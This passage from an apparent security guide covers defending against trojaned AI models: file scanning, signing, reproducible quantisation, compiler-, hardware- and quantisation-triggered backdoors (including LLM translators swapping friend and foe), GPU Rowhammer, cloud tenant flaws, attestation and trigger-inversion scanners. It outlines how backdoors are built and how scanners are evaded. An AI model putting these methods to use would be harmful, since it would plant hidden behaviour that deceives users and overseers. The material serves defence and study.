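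Scanners on Hugging Face missed all three autumn campaigns at some point. They checked the most popular fake Qwen2 model for known malware and dangerous file formats, but did not detect the harmful behaviour of its Python code. They gave no warning about ARTEX's second repository, which had no pickle file to flag. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the Mir2k files.

Attackers can also break the scanner. The Next Web (2026) describes a technique that compressed pickle files in a format Hugging Face's pickle scanner couldn't read. KIberblick notes that the hub's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, while a model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. A scan may also not have run yet. After three days online, the fake 10.2-kilobyte model still had some scans marked "Queued", and the rest showed "No issue".

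Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks templates and trailing bytes without running the model and can write a clean copy with the same weights. KIberblick had not tested it and, because it was only two days old, advised users to read its code first and run it in isolation. This is sensible for any new scanner, because it has to open files that may be malicious.

A clean scan means the scanner found none of the things it checks for. None of these tools checks for learned trojans; detecting those requires the separate methods for scanning weights.

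### Load in isolation

The next step is to load the model on a machine with no network access, no real credentials and nothing valuable on its disk. The team should record every program that starts, every file the process opens and every attempted connection. This would reveal much of the malware that scanners miss, because a cryptocurrency miner or credential stealer would try to run.

A virtual machine is safer than a container because a container shares its host's kernel. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models later published a version with a script that could escape from a container and take over the server.

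Malware can also show little activity in a test. ARTEX's second repository searched for the folders and databases of what appeared to be one model-serving platform, so it would have found little to steal on a laboratory machine without them.

Tests of a model that will work as an agent should include the tools it will have when deployed. A test without a command-line tool would never have revealed Haryati and Zychlinski's trojan. When the model had the tool but no network access, it still issued the trojan's command, though nothing left the machine, so a log of tool calls would have exposed it. Haryati and Zychlinski also recommend planting fake credentials, since any attempt to use or send one is strong evidence of an attack.

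Blocking web traffic is not enough, because the leak can go through DNS. In the experiment, a firewall that blocked everything except DNS did not stop the leak in five of six tool formats. A DNS server that answered only for approved names stopped it and logged the attempts. This control is also useful after admission, when the agent needs some network access to do its work.

### Verify the signature

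As with packages, a signature ties the files to a publisher. In Sigstore, a widely used signing system, the software hashes the content, signs the hash and stores the signature with the material needed to verify it (*Sentry*, 2025). For a model with many files, OpenSSF Model Signing, a common standard, signs a list of hashes, one per file. The team recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list.

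Signing used to require publishers to guard a secret key for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how Sigstore avoids this. The publisher logs in with an existing account and gets a short-lived certificate. A public log records the signature, so anyone can later see which identity signed the file. But an attacker who steals that account can also get a genuine signature, as with LiteLLM version 1.107.0.

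In 2026, signing models is more common than checking their signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that Nvidia signs the models in its NGC catalogue, but that users still have to check signatures manually at download. One Red Hat product includes a tool that checks them automatically before a model service starts.

The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign the weights but not templates and other supporting files, which people often edit later. An attacker can then poison the template without invalidating the signature. Signing and checking the whole release prevents this, but the paper finds that doing so is rare on open hubs.

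Many users run a model that a third party has quantised, or compressed from 16 bits per weight to about 4. This creates another gap, because the original developer's signature doesn't apply to the new file. The third party can sign it, but could just as easily sign a trojaned version. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, therefore asked whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get an identical file.

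A study examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough information to repeat the conversion to GGUF exactly, partly because the format has no field for the compiler and hardware settings. For comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux.

Often, little information was missing. In a trial with four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format from the published details alone. They then supplied two missing settings. One controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds, and the other, needed for some models, gives the precision of each tensor. With these, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on Arm processors. A match shows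 that the third party converted the weights faithfully. It doesn't rule out a trojan in the original weights, because a faithful conversion isn't designed to remove one and the files will match anyway.

### Record a bill of materials

The last step is to record what the team has admitted in a bill of materials, which lists a product's components with their versions, sources and hashes. CycloneDX, one of the standard formats, has a version for machine learning. For a downloaded LLM, the list should include the base model, any adapters, the tokenizer, the template, the libraries that load the model and the tool that quantised it. The team should also record which checks it made and who approved the result.

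The list helps the team respond to attacks, though it doesn't detect them. When KIberblick reported the malicious file on Ollama, a company with good records could have searched for its hash in minutes, even on servers where someone had renamed the file, while a company without them would have had to search every disk. The list won't show that a model includes a stranger's adapter if the supplier doesn't disclose it.

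Converting the model or merging an adapter into it produces a new file with a new hash, so the team has to add the new file to the list and repeat any checks whose results could have changed.

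## Checking compilers, accelerators and shared servers

After approving a model, a team usually changes it again before deploying it. The team may convert the file to another format, quantise it and compile it for a chip not used in testing. Each step slightly changes the arithmetic. A model without a trojan nearly always gives the same answers afterwards, but researchers have built models that pass tests in their original form and misbehave only after one of these steps. Attackers can also alter a clean model later, in the memory of the machine that runs it or through a flaw in a server shared by several customers.

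### Rounding and near ties

The differences come from the same rounding that keeps two untampered training runs from matching exactly. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds away each small number and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Suppose this sum is a classifier's score for "person", and the classifier answers "person" only if the score is above 1.00. The order of the additions then changes the answer for the same picture. A picture with a score of 3.00 would get the same answer either way. Rounding matters only for inputs very close to the model's decision boundary, which is the set of points where its answer changes.

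Real accelerators keep about seven digits in the common 32-bit format, so the differences are much smaller. Möller and colleagues used a matrix multiplication to add up the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905. The results differ because the software uses a different multiplication routine for each chip, and the routines group the additions differently.

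### Trojans triggered by the accelerator

Many companies test a model on a cheap GPU and run the service on a more powerful one. An attacker who knows this can use the difference as a trigger. In Möller and colleagues' attack, the attacker chooses an image in advance and prepares the model in two steps:

1. Train the model until its two highest scores for that image are almost tied, while keeping the weights close to their original values.
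2. Make 256 variants of the model, run the image through each on both chips, and keep a variant on which the chips disagree.

Half of the variants reorder the weights in a way that would make no difference in exact arithmetic. The others have five flipped bits. If no variant works, the attacker repeats both steps, up to six times in these experiments.

The researchers attacked three image classifiers on five platforms: an H100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and an A100 with and without partitioning. They tried 100 random images for each pair of platforms. More than 94% of the attempts succeeded, except where one classifier gave identical results on the two A100 set-ups. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. A harder version of the attack, which required the model to be wrong on one platform and right on all the others, worked for 64% to 99% of the images.

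These trojans are much narrower than the one triggered by the sticker on the stop sign, because they affect only images that the attacker chose beforehand. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images per model, but larger sets made the attack ineffective. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack survived only changes of up to about 0.0001 in the brightest pixels, whereas one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 0.004. A live camera would never reproduce an image that precisely, so a service that checks uploaded documents or photographs is a more plausible target.

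Changing the batch size (the number of inputs the chip processes together) stopped some of these trojans but not others. Running part of the calculation at lower precision cut the success rate to between 10% and 25%. The best defence was to train the model a little more on clean data, because the attack depends on a near tie that almost any change to the weights breaks. After a single training step, 6% of the trojans still worked in one classifier and fewer than 1% in the other two.

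### Trojans that appear after compilation

A graph compiler makes a model faster by combining operations. For example, it may replace ((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / 1 with 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled ordinary image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime. The outputs changed by less than a millionth, and no label changed on the 100 images they tried for each model.

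They then built models in which this tiny change, made by official, unmodified compilers, activates a trojan. The attack relies on the network's first activation layer, which passes a number on only if it is above a threshold. The researchers designed a small patch that makes some numbers in this layer larger than any clean image does. If one of them is 5.000001 before compilation and 5.000002 afterwards, a threshold between the two lets the signal through only in the compiled model. The researchers then trained the later layers to output the attacker's label whenever the signal gets through.

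Before compilation, the patch succeeded no more often than random guessing. After compilation, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 96.6% and 100% across six models, three compilers and two processors. The original and compiled versions gave the same predictions on at least 99.9% of clean images. Four trojan scanners gave the uncompiled models scores close to those of clean models. Unlike the hardware trigger, this patch works on any image.

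Testing with a different compiler may not reveal a trojan. Chen and colleagues tuned one model so that the attack worked only with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, where the attack success rate was 99.8%. In the other five combinations of compiler and processor, it was about 10.8%, close to chance for ten classes. Further training on clean data weakened the attack less than it weakened Möller and colleagues' trojans. In the two ten-class models tested, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 24% in one and 18% in the other.

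The researchers also tested the 100 most-downloaded models they could find on Hugging Face, and in 31 they found patterns that reliably made the compiled version give a different label from the original. This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because they searched for inputs on which the top two scores were nearly tied, and the resulting patterns were large. Models without trojans have near ties too, so a single disagreement between the two versions doesn't show that anyone planted a trojan.

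A compiler can also be malicious itself. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes ImpNet, an attack in which the compiler adds a trigger detector while translating a clean model. The trigger is so specific that testers have practically no chance of producing it by accident, and nothing in the original model reveals it. An engineer could inspect the compiler's output for extra branches, but this is unreliable. In a study the paper cites, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a branch added to a model. It is safer to get the compiler from its official source, pin its version and build it in isolation, as with training libraries.

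### Trojans that appear after quantisation

Quantisation changes the weights far more than compilation changes the outputs. In its simplest form, it rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step size *s*:

$$
\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w / s)
$$

If *s* is 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different models therefore turn into the same quantised model, and an attacker can choose one that behaves well until someone quantises it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this with LLMs. The attacker first trains a malicious model, in which one weight might be 0.26, and works out the range of values that round to the same result. The attacker then retrains the model on clean data but keeps every weight inside its range, which might move the example weight to 0.34. The full model uses 0.34 and behaves normally, while the quantised model uses 0.3,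 as it would have without the retraining.

In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) used the method on models that translate military messages from English to Ukrainian. The malicious training examples swapped words such as "enemy" and "ally". The researchers measured no such swaps at 16 bits per weight, but after quantisation the models swapped friend and foe in up to 85% of cases. An LLM had generated the messages from templates, and the researchers caution that such regular text may make the swap easier to learn.

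More complicated rounding does not prevent the attack. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) targeted nine GGUF formats. Quantisation raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points in one test and the rate of content the attacker wanted to promote by 85 points in another.

The publisher of a model usually can't know how each user will quantise it. Dardini and colleagues found that a trojan made for one quantisation method sometimes survived another, and that the number of bits alone did not predict whether it would. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who doesn't need to know how the user will quantise the model. The attacker publishes only an adapter, and the harmful behaviour appears when the user combines it with a quantised copy of a trusted base model.

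Repeating the conversion, as Liu and Tsai did with GGUF files, would not expose any of these trojans, because an untampered conversion activates them. But since quantisation is the trigger, the behaviour in these experiments needed no special input afterwards. Anyone who tested the quantised translator on a few dozen messages about friendly and hostile forces would have seen the problem.

### Bit flips in memory

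An attacker may also change the weights after the model has loaded. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and rapidly reading one row of cells over and over can make charge leak from neighboring rows until a bit flips. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. In a common 16-bit format, flipping just the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

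In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They produced only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they attacked, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The attacker had to run code on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's weights into a vulnerable row, and the GPU's error correction had to be off.

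Later attacks on the same type of card produced many more flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare them:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

Nvidia had recommended error correction (ECC) as the main defence. On these cards, ECC appears to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. If three bits flip, the circuit may "correct" the wrong bit and report no error. Across four types of card with ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks. With ECC on, it caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, each of which made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also used multi-bit errors to gain full control of the machine. According to The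 Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the exploit code was due for release on 15 November 2026, so defenders should assume that attackers have it.

Random damage to a model's accuracy is sabotage, not a trojan. Planting a trojan is harder because the attacker must flip particular bits, though one flip can be enough, according to the title of a 2025 paper by Li and others that Möller and colleagues cite. An attacker with full control of the machine can take the simpler route of replacing the weights file.

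All of this is laboratory work on cards with GDDR6 memory. The A100 and H100 use HBM instead, which neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor attacked.

### Hardware trojans in the chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made by someone involved in designing or manufacturing the chip. The altered circuit could detect a pattern in the data and then change a result. Möller and colleagues' attack was different because only the model was malicious and the chips had not been tampered with. Childress and colleagues warn that one malicious logic cell could reactivate a trojan that the owner had already neutralised, and that analysing the software would not reveal it. They also cite work in which LLMs helped to design hardware trojans.

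The evidence for this danger is much thinner than for the others. Childress and colleagues discuss hardware trojans in AI accelerators as a possibility that researchers have raised, and give no case from a real product. A buyer can do little to inspect a finished chip. Buying from authorised distributors makes substitution less likely, and running the same inputs on chips from two manufacturers could expose a fault in one, if the inputs activate it. FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure, are easier to check in one respect, because the configuration is a file that the owner can hash.

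### Flaws in shared AI services

Researchers have found flaws in the software that separates customers, or tenants, in commercial services. *SAPwned*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how Wiz took over SAP AI Core, a service on which businesses train and run models. Wiz argues that AI services are especially exposed because running a customer's model amounts to running arbitrary code.

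Wiz researchers started with an ordinary customer's permissions on SAP AI Core. SecurityWeek reports that they gained administrator rights over the cluster of machines behind the service and could read and modify container images (ready-made software packages) in SAP's internal registry. An attacker with that access could have put malicious code into software that other customers ran, including the code that trains or serves their models. Wiz had found similar flaws at Hugging Face and Replicate, according to SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments*.

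A flaw can also affect many cloud companies at once. The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects containers to GPUs, and many AI services depend on it. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a toolkit vulnerability, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program with full rights on the host machine. The helper accepted settings from the container, so a malicious customer could make it run code of their choice, take over the host, and steal or alter the models of every other customer on the machine.

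Nvidia published a fix in July 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record, includes a US government assessment from that month that lists no exploitation. In August 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) also warned of vulnerabilities in Triton, Nvidia's software for serving models, and urged users to update.

Wiz's researchers found and reported these flaws, which attackers could have used to tamper with other customers' models, but their findings don't show that anyone did. The flaws are still a more immediate concern than Rowhammer or a malicious chip, because an attacker needs only a customer account and an unpatched server.

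### Test the version that will run

The first check is to repeat the acceptance tests on the quantised and compiled model, with the same chip type, driver, precision and batch size as in service. If the team later changes any part of this setup, it should run the tests again. Repeating the tests is the best way to catch a quantisation trojan, if they cover the behaviour the attacker changed. For example, Dardini and colleagues' translator might pass a test on weather reports even though it would fail one on messages about enemies.

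Some scanners can't examine a compiled model because they need gradients, and compilation usually removes the code that computes them. The team should therefore scan the model after quantisation but before compilation. Chen and colleagues' results show that this scan can still miss a compiler trojan.

If the team has clean training data, it can also train the model for a few more steps before converting it. This would remove most hardware-triggered trojans and weaken compiler trojans. The extra training produces a new model, so the team has to run the tests after it.

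### Compare outputs across devices

Next, the team should run the same inputs through the original model and the deployed one, and on each type of accelerator the team uses. It should compare scores as well as labels, because two versions can agree on every label while one score moves from 0.99 to 0.55, and a change that large needs an explanation. The team can measure normal variation by putting a model it trusts through the same conversion.

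As with the warehouse detector, a comparison on clean inputs would miss any change that needs a trigger, including Chen and colleagues' trojan. The comparison is more useful after an incident. If a service makes a suspicious mistake, an engineer will probably rerun the input on a development machine, where a hardware-triggered trojan would stay inactive and the model would give the right answer. The service should keep an exact copy of the input, and the engineer should replay it on the production chip as well.

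### Hash the weights in memory

Hashing a weights file does not detect later changes to the copy in the accelerator's memory. A program can check that copy by reading the weights back and hashing them at intervals. It should compare each result with a hash taken immediately after a trusted load, because the runtime may rearrange or convert the weights as it loads them. A model with 7 billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which can be read in a little over half a second over a link that carries 25 gigabytes a second.

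If the hash changes, reloading the model from a verified file repairs the damage. The model may give wrong answers before the check finds a flipped bit. An attacker who controls the whole machine can also make the program report the expected hash.

### Turn on error correction

GPUThor can defeat ECC, but ECC still stops the earlier attacks and corrects most of the bit flips that GPUThor causes. On the cards in these studies, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the GPU down. Some cloud companies let customers switch it off, and the company that rented cards to the GPUThor researchers didn't let them switch it on, so customers should ask whether it is on.

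The GPU also counts the errors it corrects. An attacker trying to cause a double or triple flip will usually cause many single flips first, so a sudden rise in the count is a useful warning, though it may also mean the memory is failing.

### Isolate the tenants

Wiz advises against relying on containers alone to separate customers, and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Such a barrier would limit the damage from a flaw like CVE-2025-23266, but if two customers' virtual machines share one GPU, it would not necessarily stop Rowhammer, which acts on physical memory. For a sensitive model, the safest arrangement is a GPU that no other customer uses.

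The owner should also keep untrusted code off that GPU. A program needs no special rights to run GPUThor, and such a program could come with a downloaded model.

### Require attestation

A customer can't inspect a rented machine in person, but some machines can attest to their own software and firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, examined how Nvidia's H100 does this, and *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the verifier's side. In outline, the process has four steps:

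1. The verifier asks the GPU for a report and includes a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old one.
2. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration and signs the result. Its signing key depends on a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
3. The verifier checks that the key's certificates lead back to Nvidia and that Nvidia has not revoked them.
4. The verifier looks up Nvidia's reference measurements for the driver and firmware versions in the report, and compares them with the GPU's own.

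The processor that runs the customer's virtual machine produces a similar report about the software it started.

Attestation is part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and model from the company that operates the server. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the system encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for this traffic only after attestation succeeds. A model's owner can add a similar condition by encrypting the stored weights and sending the key only to a machine that passes. Without a condition like these, a machine that fails attestation will still run the model.

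According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version for processors, a valid report proves that the hardware is genuine, has a particular firmware version, and started a particular set of bytes. The report does not prove that those bytes are secure or that nobody has compromised the machine since.

The measurement may not include the weights, since the GPU's report covers firmware and settings. To include them, the customer can write a loading program that hashes the weights and puts the hash in the field AMD's report reserves for the customer's own data. The processor measures the loading program when the machine starts, so the verifier can tell whether someone has replaced the program.

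Attestation also depends on keys staying secret. In the TEE.fail attack, described by SecurityWeek, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic and recovered attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. With these keys, an attacker could run AI workloads without protection while appearing to use Nvidia's confidential computing. The attack requires physical access to the server. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that GPU attestation does not show where the machine is, so a customer can't judge that risk from the attestation report alone.

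The same paper notes that Nvidia's system works only on data-centre hardware. The supplier of the warehouse detector would need a box whose own processor supports attestation. The box would also be in a customer's building, where an attacker might have plenty of time alone with it.

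## Scanning a finished model: weight analysis and trigger inversion

A buyer who receives only a trained model can examine the model but can't screen its training data or rerun its training. The two main scanning methods are trigger inversion, which searches for an input that would activate a trojan, and weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistics in the weights, usually without running the model.

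### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

Trigger inversion keeps a model's weights fixed and adjusts the input, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed examples. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the best-known scanner of this kind. It relies on the fact that if a model has a sticker trojan, a small patch is enough to move any image into the attacker's class. In a clean model, moving every image into one class usually requires changing much more of the picture.

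The scanner takes some ordinary images, which don't have to come from the training set, and picks a candidate class *t*. It then searches for a pattern *Δ* and a mask *m*. The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The altered image is:

$$
x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta
$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise:

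$$
\sum_{x} \ell\big(f(x'),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1
$$

The first part is the classification loss, which is low when the model *f* labels the altered images as class *t*. The second part is a constant *λ* times the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. If *λ* is too small, the mask can spread over the whole image, and if it is too large, the mask shrinks until it no longer changes the label. The scanner therefore adjusts *λ* during the search so that the model still labels nearly all the altered images as *t*.

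The scanner repeats the search for every class and compares the mask sizes. Suppose a model has ten classes and the sizes are 22, 92, 95, 98, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108 and 110. The outlier test has four steps:

1. Find the median size, which is 100.5.
2. Find how far each size is from 100.5, and take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, and here it is 5.
3. Multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The result is about 7.4.
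4. Divide each size's distance from the median by this number. For the first class, 78.5 / 7.4 is about 10.6.

The scanner flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it flags the first class. The next smallest mask, 92, has an index of only 1.1. The test uses medians because an outlier hardly affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the first class would score only 2.9, because its own mask size of 22 makes the standard deviation much larger.

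The threshold of 2 is likely to flag clean models that have many classes. If the mask sizes of a clean model followed a normal distribution, each would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. A clean model with ten classes would then have about a 21% chance of a false alarm, and one with 100 classes about a 90% chance. A buyer can set a better threshold by scanning similar models known to be clean.

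The search also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. In many of TrojAI's test models, the trigger worked on only one source class. To find such a trigger, the scanner has to try every pair of source and target classes. A model with 100 classes has 9,900 such pairs, so a full search can take far too long.

### Faster and broader searches for images

Several of TrojAI's research teams tried to make this search practical. K-Arm, from a team that included Purdue University, works on one class briefly, then chooses another before finishing it, according to how small each class's mask is and how quickly it has been shrinking. The choice is partly random, so every class can be picked again. In one trojaned model, the mask for the attacker's class was larger than many others until the fifth round, but K-Arm eventually found it. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm took 62% to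 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and a similar scanner, ABS.

The search can also return scattered pixels that fool the model but look nothing like a planted trigger. TopoTrigger, from the research company SRI, penalises masks made of many separate pieces. It also runs several searches and penalises results that resemble earlier ones. A second neural network then classifies the model as trojaned or clean, based on the shape, colour and effect of the recovered triggers. That network must be trained on reference models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in their number.

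A search for a small mask can miss a trigger that changes the whole image, such as a sepia filter. UNICORN can search in other representations of the image, such as its frequencies, where such a change may be simple. The triggers it recovered for eight kinds of attack had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95.6%.

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, are slower to scan because each image has many possible boxes. In TrojAI's August 2022 round, scanners had ten minutes per model, but existing ones such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN starts with all the boxes and soon drops those that show little sign of changing to the target class. It also restricts the trigger to polygons, the shape used in these tests. It could scan a model in a few hundred seconds. On 594 models from two rounds, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for scanners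 adapted from image classification.

A recovered trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted a trojan. In ODSCAN's tests, some clean models had adversarial patches that succeeded more than half the time, while the best trigger recovered from a trojaned model often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also compares the model's confidence in the bounding boxes. Ex-Ray, another tool from the programme, checks whether a recovered trigger relies on the same neurons that normally distinguish the two classes. If it does, the trigger may be a natural trojan, a shortcut that a clean model learned by accident.

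Attackers can also make the search fail. Trigger inversion follows gradients towards the trigger, so it works only if the loss falls as a candidate gets closer to the real trigger. A team at Indiana University developed GRASP, a way of training a trojan that changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger. GRASP bypassed gradient-based scanners without weakening the trojan.

### Searching for words

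A scanner can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the loss falls, but words can't be changed in small steps. PICCOLO therefore represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It inserts this blend of words into ordinary sentences and adjusts the probabilities until the model gives the wrong answer. The words with the highest probabilities are the candidate trigger words.

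PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the suspect words, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger phrase, whose length is unknown. Reese and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 language classifiers, roughly half of them trojaned.

The search can also end with a blend of hundreds of words, which nobody could type. DBS, another scanner, controls this with a temperature, *τ*. If *z* is the score the search gives to each word, the share of word *i* in the blend is:

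$$
p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}
$$

At a temperature of 5, three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of 40%, 33% and 27%. At 1, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, and at 0.1 the first word gets more than 99.99%. A low temperature singles out one word, but a search that starts there tends to get stuck on a word that isn't the trigger. DBS lowers the temperature during the search, which gradually narrows the blend to real words. On TrojAI's models and some from other attacks, its accuracy was up to 43% higher than that of four earlier methods.

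Some models take both a picture and a question as input, and a trojan in such a model may activate only when both contain a trigger. A scanner that searches only the pictures or only the questions would miss both triggers. TIJO searches for them jointly, which raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a set of models with such trojans.

### How weight analysis works

Weight analysis usually treats the problem as another classification task, with whole models as the examples:

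1. Collect reference models that resemble the suspect model and are known to be clean or trojaned.
2. Calculate the same features for each one, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, their standard deviation, and the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its inputs.
3. Train a classifier, such as a random forest, to predict from these features whether a model is trojaned.
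4. Calculate the features of the suspect model and give them to the classifier, which returns a suspicion score.

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used this method on small networks that detect malware in PDF files. Reese and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of 0.99 and a total running time of about ten minutes for all the models in the round. Collecting the reference models takes much longer. A buyer who can't find any must train some, including trojaned ones, and guess what kinds of trojan an attacker might use.

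One method can work without reference models and suits trojans that send images of every class to a single target class, in networks whose last hidden layer produces no negative numbers. Such a network must assign to the target class both that class's ordinary images and triggered images that still contain features of all the other classes, so the target class's weights in the final layer tend to be larger. A team at the University of California San Diego added up these weights for each class and applied Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the full range.

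Suppose the totals for five classes are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.9. The gap is 1.6 and the range is 1.9, so *Q* is 0.84. This is above 0.71, the usual limit for five values at 95% confidence, so the fifth class is suspicious. The totals also vary naturally between architectures, so reference models help set a better limit.

The most direct form of weight analysis uses individual weights as features. One TrojAI team chose the 25 most informative tensors, then the 1,000 weights in them that best distinguished clean reference models from trojaned ones, and trained a linear classifier on those weights. With millions of weights and only a few hundred models, some weights will differ between the two groups by chance, so the team has to test the classifier on models it didn't use to choose the weights.

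If the reference models and the suspect model all started from the same public model, the scanner can first subtract that public model's weights from each. This leaves only the changes made in fine-tuning, where a trojan is easier to see. A buyer should therefore ask which base model the supplier used and get a copy from its original developer.

### The order of the neurons

Two networks can behave identically but have different weights files, because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Suppose one neuron multiplies the input *x* by 2, another multiplies it by 4, and the output adds three times the first result to five times the second, giving 26*x*. Swapping the neurons changes the order of the weights in the file to 4 and 2, then 5 and 3, but the output is still 26*x*. A classifier that compares weights by position would treat these as two different networks.

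The easiest solution is to sort the weights in each tensor. Both files then contain 2 and 4, followed by 3 and 5. But sorting loses information. A network with the weights 2 and 4, followed by 5 and 3, outputs 22*x*. After sorting, it would look the same as the other two.

Whether sorting helps depends on how the models were made. The table gives the linear classifier's ROC-AUC with and without it.

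| Models | Training | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | From scratch | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | From scratch | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| German road signs, vision transformer | From scratch | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI image classifiers, ResNet | Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI image classifiers, vision transformer | Fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Models trained from scratch start with different random weights, so neurons in the same position don't correspond across models. But models fine-tuned from the same original largely keep its neuron order, so sorting their neurons only discards useful information about position.

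SRI instead designed classifiers whose output can't depend on the order of the neurons. This also reduces how much they have to learn. A general formula with three inputs and terms up to the second power has 13 coefficients, but only 4 if the order of the inputs doesn't matter. On the PDF malware models, a classifier of this type had an ROC-AUC of 0.80 when given the raw weights and 0.67 when given only summaries of them. However, processing raw weights takes a lot of memory, and ten layers with a million weights each were too much for a 24-gigabyte GPU.

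### TrojAI's sealed tests

Published results for scanners are hard to compare. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the MNIST handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Few of the papers reported running time or memory use. The reviewers ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the test conditions.

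TrojAI is the largest attempt to test scanners under common rules. The US intelligence research agency IARPA announced it in 2019 and ran 24 rounds on detecting trojans, with later rounds on removing them. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models made for the programme, about half of them trojaned. The models ranged in size from a few layers to 9 billion weights.

In each detection round, the organisers published training models labelled to show which contained trojans, and kept a separate test set sealed at NIST. The research teams submitted their scanners as finished programs. NIST ran each one in a virtual machine with no internet access and posted its score. The teams therefore could not examine the test models by hand, as a buyer with a single model can.

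A team could submit about every 12 hours, so it could in principle have learned about the test set by making small changes and watching its score. To check for this, the organisers used a third, holdout set in most rounds.

The organisers also tried to prevent easy successes. They put triggers on some images where the trojan was not supposed to work, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to recognise the trigger. They made the models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, because detectors tended to mistake ordinary errors for trojans. Over time, they published fewer training models, and in some later rounds the teams received only one clean model and one trojaned model.

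### Best results by domain

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds. A dash means they list no result.

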